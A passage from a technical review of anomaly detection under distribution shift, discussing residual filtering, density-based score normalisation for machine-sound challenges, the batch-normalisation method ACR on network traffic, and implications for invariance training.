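Muhamath also explains that the separation is imperfect because shifts are not always simpler in structure than defects. On pictures of bottles, the defects were simpler, taking an average of 43 components to describe 90% of the residual energy, compared with 48 for normal images with added noise. Filtering out simple structure therefore removes parts of the defects, and the area under the precision-recall curve for marking defective pixels on bottles fell from 0.74 to 0.40. A weighted mix of the filtered and discarded parts kept about three fifths of the gain in AUROC on AeBAD-S, with only a fifth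 of the loss on the unshifted images.

The same paper has one of the few direct tests of a threshold set before the shift. Muhamath set the threshold so that 5% of clean normal bottles triggered an alarm, then added noise to the pictures. The unfiltered detector then flagged every normal bottle, while the filtered one still flagged 5%. However, he had chosen the method's settings on bottles, so this result is a best case.

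### Making scores comparable

Sometimes the reference already contains examples from the new conditions, but too few. In a series of public challenges on detecting faulty machines by sound, each machine has 990 normal recordings from familiar conditions and 10 from new ones. The 10 are scattered thinly, so even a normal recording from the new conditions tends to be far from its nearest neighbour. *Local Density-Based Anomaly Score Normalization for Domain Generalization* divides the distance to each reference recording $y$ by the distance from $y$ to its own nearest neighbour $y_1$:

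$$s(x) = \min_{y} \frac{d(x,y)}{d(y,y_1)}.$$

If recordings from familiar conditions are typically 0.01 apart and those from new conditions 0.04, a normal recording might score 0.01 under familiar conditions and 0.04 under new ones before the correction. A faulty machine under familiar conditions, at a distance of 0.03, would then score lower than the normal recording from new conditions. After the correction, both normal recordings score 1 and the faulty machine scores 3.

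Averaged over four years of the challenge and five models, the official score rose from 52.8% to 60.8% for new conditions, fell from 65.0% to 61.0% for familiar ones, and rose from 58.2% to 61.5% for both together. A variant that subtracts the density instead of dividing by it reached 62.0%. The method needs no environment labels or retraining, and it adds no computation to scoring a new recording. But it mostly evens out performance between the two conditions, and an average near 60% is still poor.

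### Using the test batch as the reference

*Zero-Shot Anomaly Detection via Batch Normalization* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) uses no checked examples and instead assumes that most inputs in any batch are normal. Its method, ACR, uses batch normalisation, a standard network layer that subtracts each feature's batch mean and divides by its batch standard deviation, so the batch itself serves as the normal reference.

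Suppose a batch contains nine normal connections with a value of 10 and one attack with a value of 20. The mean is 11 and the standard deviation is 3. The squared normalised value is 0.11 for each normal connection and 9 for the attack. If new equipment adds 5 to every value, these scores stay the same.

A network has to learn to use the test batch's statistics. On photographs with added noise, a pretrained classifier used as a detector scored 75.6 with its stored statistics and 62.5 with the test batch's. Updating batch statistics also helped little in the eight-image experiments in *SPARC*, where it changed AUROC by between $-0.5$ and $+1.5$ points. ACR instead trains on several related datasets at once and mixes examples from the others into each one as artificial anomalies. It scored 87.7 on the noisy photographs.

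For AnoShift, a benchmark of network traffic, Li and colleagues treated each year from 2006 to 2010 as a separate dataset. On traffic from 2014 and 2015, ACR reached an AUROC of 62.5 with 1% attacks and 62.0 with 20%. The best of ten other detectors scored 49.6 with 1% attacks. ACR's scores are far from reliable, but they are above chance on data where most detectors had scored well below it.

ACR depends on the assumption that most of the batch is normal. With nine attacks and one normal connection in the batch, the normal connection would score 9 and each attack 0.11. ACR would probably fail on the original AnoShift data, where attacks far outnumber normal connections. It worked in the experiment because Li and colleagues reduced the share of attacks.

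### What does this imply for invariance training?

PCIR's penalty makes normal data from different environments look alike to the detector, so that one reference serves them all. It addresses the same mismatch as a new reference does, only earlier, and it cannot restore information that an image lacks. Cao and colleagues' description of invariant representations as a remedy for features that have lost information therefore does not fit PCIR. Because PCIR and a new reference address the same mismatch, a recovered fraction near 1 shows only that retraining the encoder was unnecessary once the new normal images were available. Training on several environments might still have worked without those images.

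Nobody has run that comparison. *Renormaly* tests GNL and FiCo, which learn from altered copies of images from one set-up, but not PCIR, Red PANDA or any other method that learns from several real environments. Its own first correction also uses altered copies to decide which directions count as style, so it is partly the same kind of method. The weak results of GNL and FiCo are stronger evidence against learning invariance from guessed alterations than against invariance itself.

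The evidence is also narrow, because RobustAD and AeBAD-S vary lighting, background, viewpoint and similar imaging conditions but keep the products the same. When a hospital treats older patients or a network carries a new kind of traffic, the normal inputs themselves change. A new reference could include these inputs, whereas an encoder that ignored every such difference might miss anomalies. But describing a varied population takes more than four or sixteen examples, and the industrial results don't show how many.

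The main difference between the two approaches is the data they need. PCIR needs labelled environments before training but nothing from the new hospital. Updating the reference requires healthy slides from the new hospital, checked by a pathologist, and a new set after every change of scanner or stain. A factory can often photograph a few good parts on the first morning with a new camera, and given the RobustAD results, updating the reference would be the first thing to try there. This isn't possible when a detector has to work from its first input or when conditions change without anyone noticing.
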